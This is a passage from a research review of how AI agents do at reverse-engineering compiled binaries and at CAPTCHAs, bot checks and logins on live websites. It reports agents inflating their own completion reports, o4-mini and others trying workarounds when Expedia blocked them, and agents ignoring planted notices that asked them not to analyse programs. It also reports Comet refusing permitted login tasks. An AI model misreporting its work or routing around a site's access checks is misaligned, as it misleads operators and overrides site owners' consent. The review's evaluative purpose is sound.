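| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

Sol solved 31.5% of graded binaries in the standard setting and 55.8% per attempt in the setting without a budget cap. In the standard setting, it used an average of 196 of its 500 steps and 88 minutes of its six hours, so most runs probably ended well before the limits. Sol also lost only eight binaries to refusals and other ungraded runs. The change of harness may therefore explain much of the gap, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 on CAPTCHAs, but several things changed at once, so the experiment can't isolate the harness's effect.

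Astra's 99.2% is easy to misread as its success rate. If all binaries were equally hard and attempts were independent, the retry formula would give a much lower chance *p* of success per attempt:

```text
1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.992
p = 1 − 0.008^(1/4) ≈ 0.70
```

Astra succeeded in 88.0% of attempts, and its failures were concentrated on a minority of difficult binaries. If every attempt had had an 88% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 157 of the 262 binaries in all four attempts and almost certainly every binary at least once. It actually solved 191 in all four attempts and failed every attempt at two.

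For 69 binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions. These count as solved under pass@4 because the researchers' private grader identifies a correct one. An analyst with a real unknown program has no such grader. Someone who chose one of Astra's four answers at random would be right 88.0% of the time, the same as with a single attempt, and only 57% of the time on the 69 mixed cases. More attempts help only if someone can tell which answer is correct. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether Astra could do this, so the practical value of the extra 11 points is unknown.

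Agents can check their work more easily on some programs than on others. An agent that has written a decoder can compress a file of its own, decode the archive and compare the result with the original. The hidden behaviours in the games produce no message, sound or counter to confirm that they have occurred. Averaged over the four programming languages, Astra solved 99.6% of compressors and 68% of games per attempt, while Sol solved 94% of compressors and 13% of games. This fits the idea that agents do best when they can test their own answers, though the games may also be harder for other reasons.

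Some failures came from unclear instructions. In the malware tasks, a cleanup tool gets no credit for removing an effect if it also damages harmless data. Adding one sentence about the grading raised Opus 5.5's overall rate from 76.3% to 82.1%, the figure in the table. The same sentence made almost no difference for Mythos 5.1.

### Names, compiler settings and protection

The researchers compiled each program in several ways, which let them change one property while keeping the rest the same. The results in this part come from the standard setting unless stated otherwise.

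Removing the symbols, which include the names of functions and variables, lowered the scores of the four weakest models by between 50% and 71%. The scores of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fell by between 10% and 15%. Astra scored 5.39 with names and 5.36 without them, a difference well within chance. The weaker models apparently use names such as `decode_header` to work out what a function does and where to look next. Astra seems to manage without them, at least in programs of this size.

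Symbols also mark where functions begin and help separate the program's own code from library code. A weaker model may therefore lose time finding its way around a stripped binary even if it can read each function well. Replacing every name with a meaningless one, while leaving the rest of the symbol table intact, would distinguish this problem from the loss of meaningful names.

Compiler optimisation rewrites code to run faster, for example by merging a small function into the functions that call it. Static linking copies library code into the binary, so there is more code to search. Both traditionally hinder human analysts, but neither made much difference to the four strongest models. Optimisation lowered the weaker models' scores by 17% to 41%.

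Protection had by far the largest effect. With the compiler settings fixed, it lowered Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra lost only 0.10 points, though each point it earned cost about 1.5 times as much on protected binaries as on unprotected ones. Fable ranked second to Astra on the unprotected versions, so it could evidently understand the programs once it could read them, but it rarely got through the protection.

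The baseline for these comparisons includes only one unprotected version of each of 16 programs, so a few unusual runs could shift it. With safeguards and limits removed, Sol still did worse on protected binaries, but the drop was smaller. Per attempt, it fully solved 63.5% of all unprotected binaries and between 43.8% and 50.0% under the eight combinations of protection. It is therefore fairly certain that protection lowers the solve rate, but the size of the drop depends on the conditions.

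The researchers also hid polite notices in their programs asking AI agents not to analyse the programs. Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised in a single step that the notices had no effect and carried on. In one configuration, a notice even helped an agent find the protected code. The researchers reported that the idea had failed and switched the notices off.

### Recovering names is a different task

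If names matter to weaker models, a model that can restore them would help. REBENCH measures this ability directly. Won and colleagues compiled open-source C and C++ programs, stripped them, and replaced every remaining name and type in the decompiled code with a placeholder such as VAR1. They then asked seven open models to fill in the placeholders.

This is hard partly because the decompiler loses the grouping of data. In one example, a programmer had defined a structure with three fields, and the decompiler returned three separate variables. The researchers established the right answers by checking each variable's position in memory against an unstripped copy of the same program.

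Function names are also hard to grade. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time, so they split names into words and accept synonyms. If the correct name is `extract_trim_name` and the model proposes `get_file_name`, "get" matches "extract" and "name" matches "name". They give this example an F1 score of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the model's words are right with how many of the correct words it found. The usual definition would also count the wrong word "file" against the model, giving a score of 0.67.

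The results were poor even with synonyms accepted. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.16 for function names on programs for 64-bit Intel processors. They did better on 32-bit Intel programs, where the best reached 0.38. No model reached 0.06 for types on any processor. Optimisation lowered scores sharply, with the best score for variable names on 64-bit programs falling from 0.21 to 0.065 or less.

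SRE-Bench and REBENCH measure different things, which may explain why their findings on optimisation seem to conflict. An agent that calls a variable `counter` where the programmer wrote `attempts` may lose credit in REBENCH even if it understands the function perfectly. A low REBENCH score may also partly reflect information lost in compilation, whereas SRE-Bench tests behaviour, which compilation preserves.

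The models were also far weaker, with 13 to 15 billion parameters, no tools, and an input limit of 1,024 tokens. REBENCH is good evidence that small models can't reliably restore names from one function at a time, but it doesn't show how well Astra or Opus 5.5 could do it with a whole program and a debugger.

### Where agents get stuck

Benkraouda and colleagues recorded which stages agents reached in 88 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security-competition exercises in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. They did this because a solve rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to open the file or stopped one step short of the answer. They tested nine models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, all older than the leaders on SRE-Bench. Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62.4% of the challenges with the default prompt.

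Of the 88 challenges, 61 come from the harder of two collections, NYU-CTF. These are the shares of runs there that reached each stage:

| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated the conditions for a valid input | 49% | 19% |
| Built a script to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

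The unsuccessful agents were as likely as the successful ones to obtain readable code and follow its branches, but less likely to recognise what the code was computing. This supports the view that decompilers give agents access to a program's code but leave them with the difficulty of understanding it.

The verdicts on comprehension are imperfect because a language model made them from the agents' reasoning and commands. One of the researchers checked 15 runs by hand and agreed with 88.3% of the verdicts. In six of the seven disagreements, the researcher saw understanding that the model had missed. Such errors may partly explain why only 49% of solved runs were credited with stating the conditions. Some agents also find the answer without a full analysis.

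Agents that succeeded also tended to go from reading the code to writing a script, while those that failed repeated commands and decompiled the same program again. Telling an agent to write a script sooner wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent that understands the code is more ready to write one.

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. Their main evidence is that providing more resources turned only 10% to 15% of failed runs into successes. For example, raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge let Opus 4.7 solve 14% of the challenges it had failed, or about four. Because each configuration ran only once, Opus 4.7 might have solved some of those on a second try at $3.

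In SRE-Bench, by contrast, Sol had no budget cap and solved 5.8% of binaries per attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at maximum effort. In Reveree, higher effort slightly lowered Opus 4.7's score, from 51.7% at the lowest setting to 44.8% at the highest. The budgets may explain the difference. If an agent has a fixed $3, more reasoning at each step leaves money for fewer steps. An extra $2 is also small next to the $42.50 that Sol spent on an average SRE-Bench binary. Reveree's results show that small budget increases rarely help, but they can't rule out that a much larger increase would.

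### Why small and public programs inflate scores

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 main tasks in CrackMeBench but fully solved only 3.8% of the binaries in SRE-Bench. CrackMeBench uses crackmes, which are small programs written as reverse-engineering exercises. The agent has to find an input that the program accepts. The 12 main programs have 17 to 54 lines of source code each, so a model can read a whole program at once and never has to search for the important part or track how distant functions interact.

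Counting only full solutions somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because solving an SRE-Bench binary requires completing six tasks. But GPT-5.5 completed only 17% of the individual SRE-Bench tasks, despite having up to six hours instead of five minutes.

On the same 12 small programs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 five. Agents could submit up to three answers per program. David and Gervais call this pass@3, although all three answers come from one run rather than three separate attempts. The extra answers made no difference, because in all 60 runs, including those on eight public programs, the agent either got its first answer right or ran out of time without submitting one. CrackMeBench therefore measures how quickly a model reaches an answer as well as whether it can. Sometimes an agent had already found the relevant check but kept exploring until the five-minute limit.

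The models scored lower on the eight public programs, even though solutions to them may be available online. GPT-5.5 solved three, Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. The public programs are more complicated and use less familiar input formats, which evidently outweighed any benefit from earlier exposure.

Spence and colleagues tested size and exposure more directly. They gave Sol and GPT-5.5 the same decoding task with three unprotected compressors, each compiled in eight ways:

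| Compressor | Sol solved | GPT-5.5 solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program of about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| The public program gzip with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
| New full-size program from SRE-Bench | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

The small program was easy even though neither model could have seen it before. The altered gzip was easy too, probably because a model that identifies the program as gzip only has to work out the changes. However, eight versions of one program are not eight independent tests, and the full-size compressor may have a more difficult design as well as more code. The experiment is good evidence that a benchmark needs programs that are both large and new, but it doesn't measure how much each property contributes to the difficulty.

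In binary analysis, even a vague memory of a program can help. Someone who knows that a binary is a version of gzip understands roughly how the whole program is organized before reading any of it. In tasks such as bug fixing, the program's general purpose is usually known already, and the main danger is that the model remembers the exact fix.

Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the answers by asking for each flag without providing the program. Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 flags (7.4%) exactly in picoCTF, the easier collection. No model reproduced a complete flag from NYU-CTF. The test detects only recall of the flag itself, so it would miss a model that had forgotten the flag but remembered how someone solved the challenge.

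They also renamed challenges that a model had already solved and reran them. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 failed about 8% of these and GPT-5 failed 30%. The models may have recognised the original names, but GPT-5 had solved each challenge only once and might have failed some of them on a second run with nothing changed. The models still solved most of the renamed challenges, so memory can't explain most of the results.

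A high score on picoCTF is poor evidence that an agent can read a compiled binary. Opus 4.7 solved 92.6% of the challenges, but many of them come with source code, and across all models only 6% of successful runs involved disassembling or decompiling anything.

ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark by John Yang and colleagues, deliberately removes the decompiler. As Spence and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can learn a lot by choosing inputs and watching the output. Trying 3 and 4 on the login function from earlier would be enough to find the threshold without reading any code.

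Trying inputs works badly for finding behaviour that depends on a rare one. If a feature responds to only one of the 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, a million random trials have about a 0.02% chance of finding it. Documentation can reveal some of this behaviour, and so can a model's memory of source code it saw in training. ProgramBench includes well-known open-source projects such as SQLite and FFmpeg, and a model that rebuilds one of them may be relying on that memory. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar binaries than success on SRE-Bench.

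## Measurements on live websites

A live website can stop an agent from continuing, whereas an agent analysing a binary works on its own copy of the file. The most common check on websites involves no puzzle. In tests of agents on four widely used services, the state of the browser and the account often mattered more than skill at puzzles. In one large audit that used an agent for ordinary web work, security checks caused about a quarter of the failures, roughly as many as crashes and timeouts did.

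### How common the checks are

To find out which checks websites use, Ousat and colleagues took the 500,000 most popular sites in Google's February 2026 Chrome User Experience Report and tried to download each one's landing page. They retrieved 350,174 pages and searched the code for four services. About 10% of the pages, 35,786, contained at least one:

| Service | Sites | Share of sites with a check | Sets a puzzle? |
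|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% | Never |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 8,908 | 25% | If the background signals are inconclusive |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% | No, at most a checkbox |
| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% | Usually |

The 10% is a lower bound because the crawl didn't go past the landing page, and websites usually put these checks on the pages where visitors sign up, log in or pay. The crawl also missed checks that load only after a visitor clicks something or accepts cookies, and it didn't look for other services. The MirrorCAPTCHA survey of login and registration pages found CAPTCHAs on 21% of sites, although its agent was more likely than a simple download to trigger them.

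A page can also load reCAPTCHA v3 while its owner ignores the scores, so the crawl doesn't show how many sites act on them. The four counts add up to 35,787, only one more than the number of sites, so almost every site is counted under only one service. The crawl may therefore have missed v2 grids on sites that run v3 first and show the grid only to visitors with low scores.

Website owners have good reason to be suspicious of automated logins. Ousat and colleagues cite a Verizon analysis in which credential stuffing, the automated testing of stolen passwords, made up 19% of daily login attempts. An employee's agent that logs in to an expense system also fills in a username and password automatically, and the site's owner can't see who asked it to.

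### What a score-based check can observe

A check without a puzzle has to judge visitors from what their browsers reveal. @IT lists five kinds of signal that current products combine:

- the browser fingerprint, a set of details such as version, screen size and fonts that together distinguish one browser from another
- the history stored in cookies
- the way the browser opens an encrypted connection, which can differ between an ordinary browser and a script
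- how often the visitor requests pages
- patterns in how the visitor uses the page

The language model controls few of these signals. It affects how often the agent requests a page and, to some extent, what the agent does there. The fingerprint, cookies and connection come from the browser and computer the agent uses. Even the mouse movements depend largely on the harness.

A person with an unusual browser can look suspicious for the same reasons. The signals also don't show whether a visitor means to pay a bill or break into an account.

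### Six agents on seven login pages

Ousat and colleagues built seven login pages, each with a different check: hCaptcha at an easy and a hard setting, reCAPTCHA v2 with and without its checkbox, reCAPTCHA v3, and Turnstile with and without a visible widget. The pages had been online for more than eight months before the final tests and had received ordinary visits several times a week, which gave the services some normal traffic to learn from.

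The study covers eight agents. Six took part in the first test with their default settings:

- cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, both of which have built-in CAPTCHA solvers
- Manus, a commercial cloud agent
- BrowserOS and Perplexity's Comet, two browsers with built-in agents
- Nanobrowser, an extension that runs in the user's own browser

Each agent made 20 attempts at each page. The prompt supplied a username and password and told the agent to try to solve any verification challenge. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent passed the challenge and submitted the form. The researchers inspected the final page instead of relying on the agent's report.

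| Check | Main results |
|---|---|
| hCaptcha | The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern could pass, but no agent solved certain hard puzzles |
| reCAPTCHA v2 with checkbox | The same two agents could pass; Manus and BrowserOS often found the puzzle but failed it |
| Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 | Nanobrowser passed every time without seeing a grid; the two cloud agents could solve the grid when it appeared |
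| Turnstile | Nanobrowser and Browser Use passed; Skyvern ticked the visible checkbox itself in almost every run |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Only Nanobrowser passed consistently |

The results for visible puzzles agree with the laboratory tests. No agent solved the hCaptcha puzzles that involved picking out similar objects, dragging pipes into a route or fitting a piece into place. A built-in solver gave no advantage on checks without a puzzle, such as reCAPTCHA v3. Both cloud agents could pass reCAPTCHA v2, but neither passed v3 consistently.

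Comet refused every attempt over concerns about bypassing login procedures, despite being prompted to go ahead. Its score of zero is therefore evidence about Perplexity's safety policy rather than Comet's ability or the strength of the checks.

Manus also scored zero on all seven pages, but its result is harder to interpret. It often failed at the puzzles, but that can't explain its failures on v3, which has none. Every page had a check, so the test doesn't show whether Manus could have completed the form without one. With no successes in 20 attempts, its true success rate could also still be as high as about 17%.

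Nanobrowser was the only agent working inside a person's everyday browser, so its success on v3 could have come from the agent or from the browser. This test couldn't separate the two because cloud agents come with a fixed browser.

### Changing the browser and the model separately

In a second experiment, the researchers tested Browser Use, Skyvern, OpenManus and SeeAct, four agents that they could run themselves. They ran each agent in four configurations that differed in the browser and its account and history, but kept the task and the agent's way of clicking the same. Each agent made 20 attempts at each of three checks in every configuration, for a total of 960 attempts.

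Each combination succeeded in either at least 18 of its 20 attempts or none. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected all four agents in the same three configurations, with a score of 0.1. It accepted all four in the remaining configuration, where successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 would have produced the same results.

The four agents clicked and typed in different ways, but v3 treated them alike. This suggests that the state of the browser and the account decided the outcome. However, Ousat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which software got high v3 scores by imitating human mouse movement and timing, so behaviour may matter more under other conditions.

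Invisible Turnstile, by contrast, accepted one agent in all four configurations, rejected another in all four, and accepted each of the other two in three. Its verdict therefore depended on both the browser and how the agent controlled it.

Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 accepted only two of its 16 combinations. The researchers write that neither version of reCAPTCHA is affected by how an agent clicks and types, but this appears to be true only of v3, because in their results table v2 rejected two of the four agents in every configuration.

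They then kept the browser in a state that v3 accepted and changed the language model. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, each made 100 login attempts in Skyvern and 100 in Browser Use. The share of completed logins ranged from 55% to 99%, but every completed login received a score of 0.9 or higher. The other attempts failed because the agent didn't fill in and submit the form. These results match what the theory predicted for score-based checks.

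The lowest completion rate, 55%, came from the open model gpt-oss-120b in Skyvern. The same model completed 98% of its logins in Browser Use. As in the laboratory tests, a model's weak result depended heavily on the software around it.

The study also tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services. All seven returned a valid answer to every reCAPTCHA v2 challenge, in 100 trials each. On v3 they succeeded 23% of the time on average, and three never succeeded. This is probably because anyone can solve a v2 puzzle on a visitor's behalf, while v3 evaluates the visitor's session.

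These experiments are strong evidence that browser and account signals can outweigh ability, but weaker evidence of which signals matter. The account's history and the data stored in the browser changed together, so either could have raised the v3 score. Twenty visits with the same account are also not independent tests, because Google may judge them all by the same history. The researchers used only desktop Chrome and warn that v3 scores can drift over time and differ between sites.

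Ousat and colleagues point out that a check can rely only on signals that ordinary people have, which attackers can also acquire. An honest company that starts a clean browser for every job may look more suspicious than a criminal with an old account. The researchers recommend tying trust to a particular device, so that an attacker can't transfer it, and treating a solved puzzle as weak evidence that the visitor is human. Another proposal is for agents to identify themselves with a cryptographic signature.

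### Tests by companies that sell bot detection

Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* presents a commercial detection product and claims, based on a test with OpenAI's Operator agent, that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents in real browsers. In the company's October 2026 results, however, v3 flagged between 72% and 100% of agent runs, hCaptcha between 0% and 16%, and Turnstile none.

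Roundtable competes with all three services, so it benefits from reporting low figures for hCaptcha and Turnstile. Its high figure for v3 is somewhat more believable because it goes against that interest. The figure also agrees with the finding of Ousat and colleagues that v3 rejects most agents in their default browsers. The earlier claim about Operator may have been correct too, if Operator's browser was in a state that v3 accepted at the time.

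The October test had 20 runs for each combination of agent and service. A rate from 20 runs must be a multiple of 5%, so the figures of 16% and 72% must come from pooling several combinations or leaving out some runs. Zero flags in 20 runs doesn't rule out occasional detection.

The two studies seem to disagree about Turnstile, which flagged nothing in October but rejected several combinations in the university experiment. They may have used different agents. Ousat and colleagues found that Turnstile accepted one agent in every browser and always rejected another, so a test using only agents like the first would have found no flags.

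The outcomes also differ, because Roundtable counted flags and the university researchers counted completed logins. An agent that never ticks Turnstile's checkbox fails to log in, even though Turnstile may not have flagged it. This can't explain all the rejections, because the experiment with four browser configurations used the invisible version of Turnstile, which has no checkbox. The difference in agents and browsers is therefore the better explanation, but confirming it would require running the same agents in the same browsers on both sets of pages.

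The hCaptcha results are even less comparable. Roundtable's earlier test, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, treats hCaptcha as one of five "invisible CAPTCHAs", while the university's pages displayed hCaptcha's puzzles. If the October test also used hCaptcha invisibly, a low rate of flags doesn't mean the agents could have solved the puzzles.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar test by another seller, Resemble AI. Six existing tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of the agents, while Resemble AI's product caught at least 98.8%. The company did not report the sample size or the share of real people its product flags by mistake.

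A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of people flagged by mistake, because a product that flags every visitor also catches every agent. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 visitors are agents. A product that catches 98.8% of agents would flag about 49 of them. If it also flagged 5% of the 950 people, or about 48, almost half of the flagged visitors would be human.

### An audit of 456 data brokers

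The tests described so far sent agents to pages chosen for their checks. Agents doing other work meet checks only occasionally, and they fail for many other reasons. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) used an agent to look for dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or obstruct users. The agent, GPT-5 running in Browser Use, visited the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It followed the steps for Californians to request a copy of their data and stopped before submitting a request.

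It completed the steps on about 81% of the sites. The researchers sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Unstable automation, such as browser crashes and timeouts | 26.7% |
| Security barriers, such as CAPTCHAs and rate limits | 25.8% |
| Incomplete use of a form, such as not opening its second page | 24.4% |
| Not finding the request procedure | 10.1% |
| Instructions in unreadable formats, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
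| Malformed plans or output from the agent | 5.1% |

If these shares apply to the 19% of sites where the agent failed, security barriers stopped it on about 5% of all sites. That figure is approximate. The agent failed on roughly 88 sites, and the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 88, so some failures may appear under more than one cause.

Bot checks could have a larger effect than the study measured. The agent never submitted a form, so it would not have encountered checks that reject visitors on submission. It also classified its own failures, and a page that silently stops responding to a browser flagged as suspicious can look like an ordinary timeout. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise the agent or get around any block, so they probably encountered more blocks than a less scrupulous operator would have.

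The agent also overstated how many procedures it had completed. On the 100 sites the researchers had already examined by hand, it reported completing 95%, but verification confirmed only 87%. On the other 356 sites, the figure fell from 89% to 79%. An operator relying on the agent's reports would have missed about half of the failures.

### What five models did at a CAPTCHA and a pop-up

For *BrowserArena* (2025), Anupam, Brown and colleagues asked members of the public to submit web tasks and mark the steps that went wrong. CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners were among the recurring problems in 109 tasks. The researchers then studied each problem with five models of that time, all running in Browser Use.

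The CAPTCHA test used 220 tasks that required Expedia, a travel site that reliably blocked the agents. When blocked, most models tried to reach the page again through a direct link, a new tab or a Google search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more likely than the others to switch to a different website. Gemini 2.5 Pro also switched websites more often than it opened a new tab. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of workarounds, including some that no other model used.

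Anupam and colleagues conclude that o4-mini is better at getting around CAPTCHAs, but they counted the methods each model tried, not how often it reached the information. The model could equally have tried a wider variety of methods because its first attempts kept failing. Another weakness is that o4-mini classified all the records, including its own.

An agent blocked by Expedia can accept the block and move to another travel site, despite the user's instruction to use Expedia, or it can follow the instruction and keep looking for a way in. A task-completion score would reward the second response whether or not the site's owner had agreed to the visit.

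The pop-up test used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that couldn't process screenshots, never detected the banner, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. o4-mini and Llama 4 closed the banner more often than Claude and Gemini. o4-mini was the only model that closed the banner in about as many tasks as it reported completing.

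DeepSeek-R1's reports of success may have been accurate even though the banner was still open, which is why Anupam and colleagues treat them as misleading. The tasks involved finding information such as the day's headlines, and a banner that hides a headline from a person doesn't necessarily remove it from the HTML. An agent that reads the page as text could still have found the right answer. The test recorded whether the model reported finishing, not whether its answer was correct. In the public's votes on the original tasks, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of the five models.

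### Sites that never enter the results

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests AMUSER, a system in which agents act as customers and suggest improvements to a website. The agents ran 145 simulations on the sites of six British banks and four fashion retailers, with tasks such as finding a credit card or a returns policy.

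The researchers had to exclude the fashion retailer Shein because its bot detection blocked their agents. They report that several sites check for non-residential network addresses and inconsistent browser fingerprints. An agent on a rented server can fail the address check before it clicks anything. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that a robust solution would require the site's owner to approve the agent's network address. Testing pages behind a login, where the checks may be stricter, would also require the owner to provide a test account.

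Benchmarks that leave out sites agents can't enter make agents look better on the live web than they are. *BrowserArena* notes that WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark on live websites, left out sites that required a CAPTCHA or a login. A high score on such a benchmark shows how well an agent uses the remaining sites, but not how many sites would block it.

AMUSER also provides a live example of the modality gap. It compared its agents, which used screenshots, with an earlier system that reads only HTML. On one bank's branch finder, the HTML-only system reported that the distance to each branch was prominently displayed, but a visitor had to scroll down to see it. The system could read the distance in the HTML but couldn't see where it would appear on the screen. In the BBC case, by contrast, reading the HTML may have helped.

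### Separating the causes of a live failure

Score-based checks can only be studied live. A researcher can save an image grid and give it to 20 models, but a v3 score applies only to one visit and can't be replayed. HLL's check of action traces imitates only part of the scoring process. Live tests also include events around the puzzle, such as a form that fails to load or an agent that refuses to log in.

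Several conditions can change at once during tests on live websites. Ousat and colleagues limited themselves to 20 attempts per combination partly because services restrict repeated visits and adapt their scores. An agent's tenth attempt may therefore meet a stricter check than its first. If two agents share a network address, the first one's failures could lower the second one's score. Websites also change their layout and security settings, so a difference between test results in March and October may have nothing to do with the agents.

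Researchers can reduce this problem by alternating the agents and recording separately whether the site displayed a puzzle, whether the service accepted the visit and whether the agent submitted the form. Testing the agent on a login page without any check would show how often it fails for other reasons. Having people use the same pages would show how many of them the service turns away, which the experiments by Ousat and colleagues did not measure.

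## Logging in: trials with test accounts and the rules agents follow

Researchers have rarely given agents valid usernames and passwords and counted how often they logged in. In the main trial, one agent succeeded on about two-thirds of its attempts and another on about one in six. Better models would fix only some of these failures, because sometimes the agent lacks the phone or key that the site requires, and sometimes its developer has instructed it to stop. In those cases a person can finish the login if one is available when the agent asks.

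### Two agents at 20 login pages

Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, tested how far a beginner could get with off-the-shelf tools for collecting data from websites. They created test accounts on 20 well-known sites and gave the agents the passwords. Ten sites, including PayPal, Netflix and GitHub, asked only for a username and password. The other ten, including Amazon, Facebook and Expedia, also sent a code by email. One agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with browsing tools, and the other was Simular.ai, a commercial agent that operates a real browser. These are the shares of runs that succeeded, with five CAPTCHA demonstration pages for comparison:

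| Pages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simular.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Password only | 20% | 63% |
| Password and emailed code | 12% | 70% |
| CAPTCHA demonstrations | 5% | 10% |

Three runs on each of ten sites make 30 runs, so Simular.ai's 63% and 70% correspond to 19 and 21 successes. The difference could easily be chance, but the results don't show the drop that extra steps should cause. In the sample prompt for Expedia, the agent also has to log in to Gmail to fetch the code. With a 63% chance at each of two independent logins, it would get through both only 40% of the time. The drop may be missing because the researchers sorted sites by the steps in the login, not by how strictly each site screens browsers. PayPal and Apple are both in the password-only group.

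The gap between the two agents is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because Bhardwaj and colleagues don't break down the failures. Claude may have mishandled the forms, the sites may have rejected its browser, or it may have declined to enter a password. The researchers also cleared saved sessions between runs, which kept the runs comparable but may have made each visit look like a login from a new device.

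The agents also needed plenty of help. On login pages, Claude typically took five or more retries with a lot of debugging, and Simular.ai took two to four. The prompts asked the agents to record their own successes, which is risky because agents often overstate them, though the researchers also saved screenshots.

The paper shows average login times only on a chart. On simple static pages, the agents took 10 to 20 seconds. Under their prompts, the agents had to give up if a site failed to load within 50 seconds, or within 500 seconds when they had to fetch an emailed code. A login with a code can therefore take several minutes and still count as a success.

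Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its low scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The trial is better evidence that an agent can log in with an emailed code, at least on some sites and with some retries.

### Why other studies skip the login

*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 account-settings and privacy tasks, such as switching off marketing emails, across 28 live websites. The researchers believe it is the first benchmark to use live websites tied to user accounts. They dropped every site that required a second factor. On the remaining sites, the agents never logged in themselves, because a separate program did so by replaying recorded clicks or using a Google account that was already logged in.

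Single sign-on, in which one account opens many sites, therefore worked in the study without testing whether the agent could log in. Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.5% of the tasks without directions to the right page, but that score covers only what it did after login.

Skyvern's *Web Bench* includes logins and two-factor authentication among its 5,750 tasks on 452 websites. Collab365's *New benchmark shows web agents still fail at half of common work* puts the scores at above 70% for read-only tasks and 46.6% for tasks that involve writing or submitting something. The second group combines logins with filling in forms and downloading files, so neither figure is a login success rate. Skyvern sells one of the agents it tested.

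Published tests in which the agent itself handles single sign-on or a passkey are very hard to find. One reason is that a researcher needs a test account on every site, as Chowdhury and colleagues noted, and repeated attempts can lock it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy study of five commercial AI services, switched to manual logins after running into lockouts while setting up its automated browser.

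### What a better model can't supply

Agents fail at some login pages even when they have everything they need to log in. Skyvern found that some agents couldn't close a pop-up, and that others clicked "Submit" and assumed they had finished when a CAPTCHA had appeared. Better models and harnesses can fix such failures.

Agents can't approve a push notification on the user's phone or supply the fingerprint or PIN that unlocks a passkey. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes an equivalent of passkeys for agents, states that agents cannot use passkeys directly.

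An agent with access to the user's mailbox can enter an emailed code without human help, as Simular.ai did. But this weakens the second factor, because the code is supposed to show that the person logging in controls something besides the password, and an attacker who compromises the agent can get both. Many services also email password-reset links, so access to the mailbox can give access to many other accounts.

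### Handing one step to a person

*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for human handovers that Alibaba Cloud designed and sells. The agent works inside an isolated virtual computer, which it controls through a programming interface. When it gets stuck, a person sees the same screen as a live video stream, takes over the mouse and keyboard, and then returns control. The browser stays open, so the agent continues in the session where the person logged in. The person types the password straight into the page, so it doesn't have to pass through the model's input.

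They tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chrome, alone and with a person available:

| Task | Agent alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text under a floating advertisement | 27% | 97% |
| Passing a CAPTCHA | 64% | 95% |
| Entering a password | Not allowed | 100% |

Piao and colleagues report a 48% improvement on CAPTCHAs, relative to the starting success rate. This is a gain of 31 percentage points. If the person took over only when the agent would have failed, human help prevented 31 of every 36 failures, or 86%.

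These numbers are weak evidence. The company tested its own product and doesn't say how many runs it made. The paper's list of contributions describes the evaluation as "with hypothetical data", although the results section presents the tests as real experiments. Having a person step in very likely helps with CAPTCHAs, but measuring how much would take an independent test.

A handover also happens only if the agent detects that it needs one. The agents that mistook a CAPTCHA for a finished form would not have asked for help, and a person who wasn't watching would find out only on discovering that the work was missing.

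### The cost of waiting

Piao and colleagues put the average takeover at 15 to 30 seconds, with CAPTCHAs at the lower end. This is the time a person spends at the controls. In an unattended task, the agent usually loses far more time waiting for that person to arrive:

```text
total time = working time + number of handovers × (average wait + takeover time)
```

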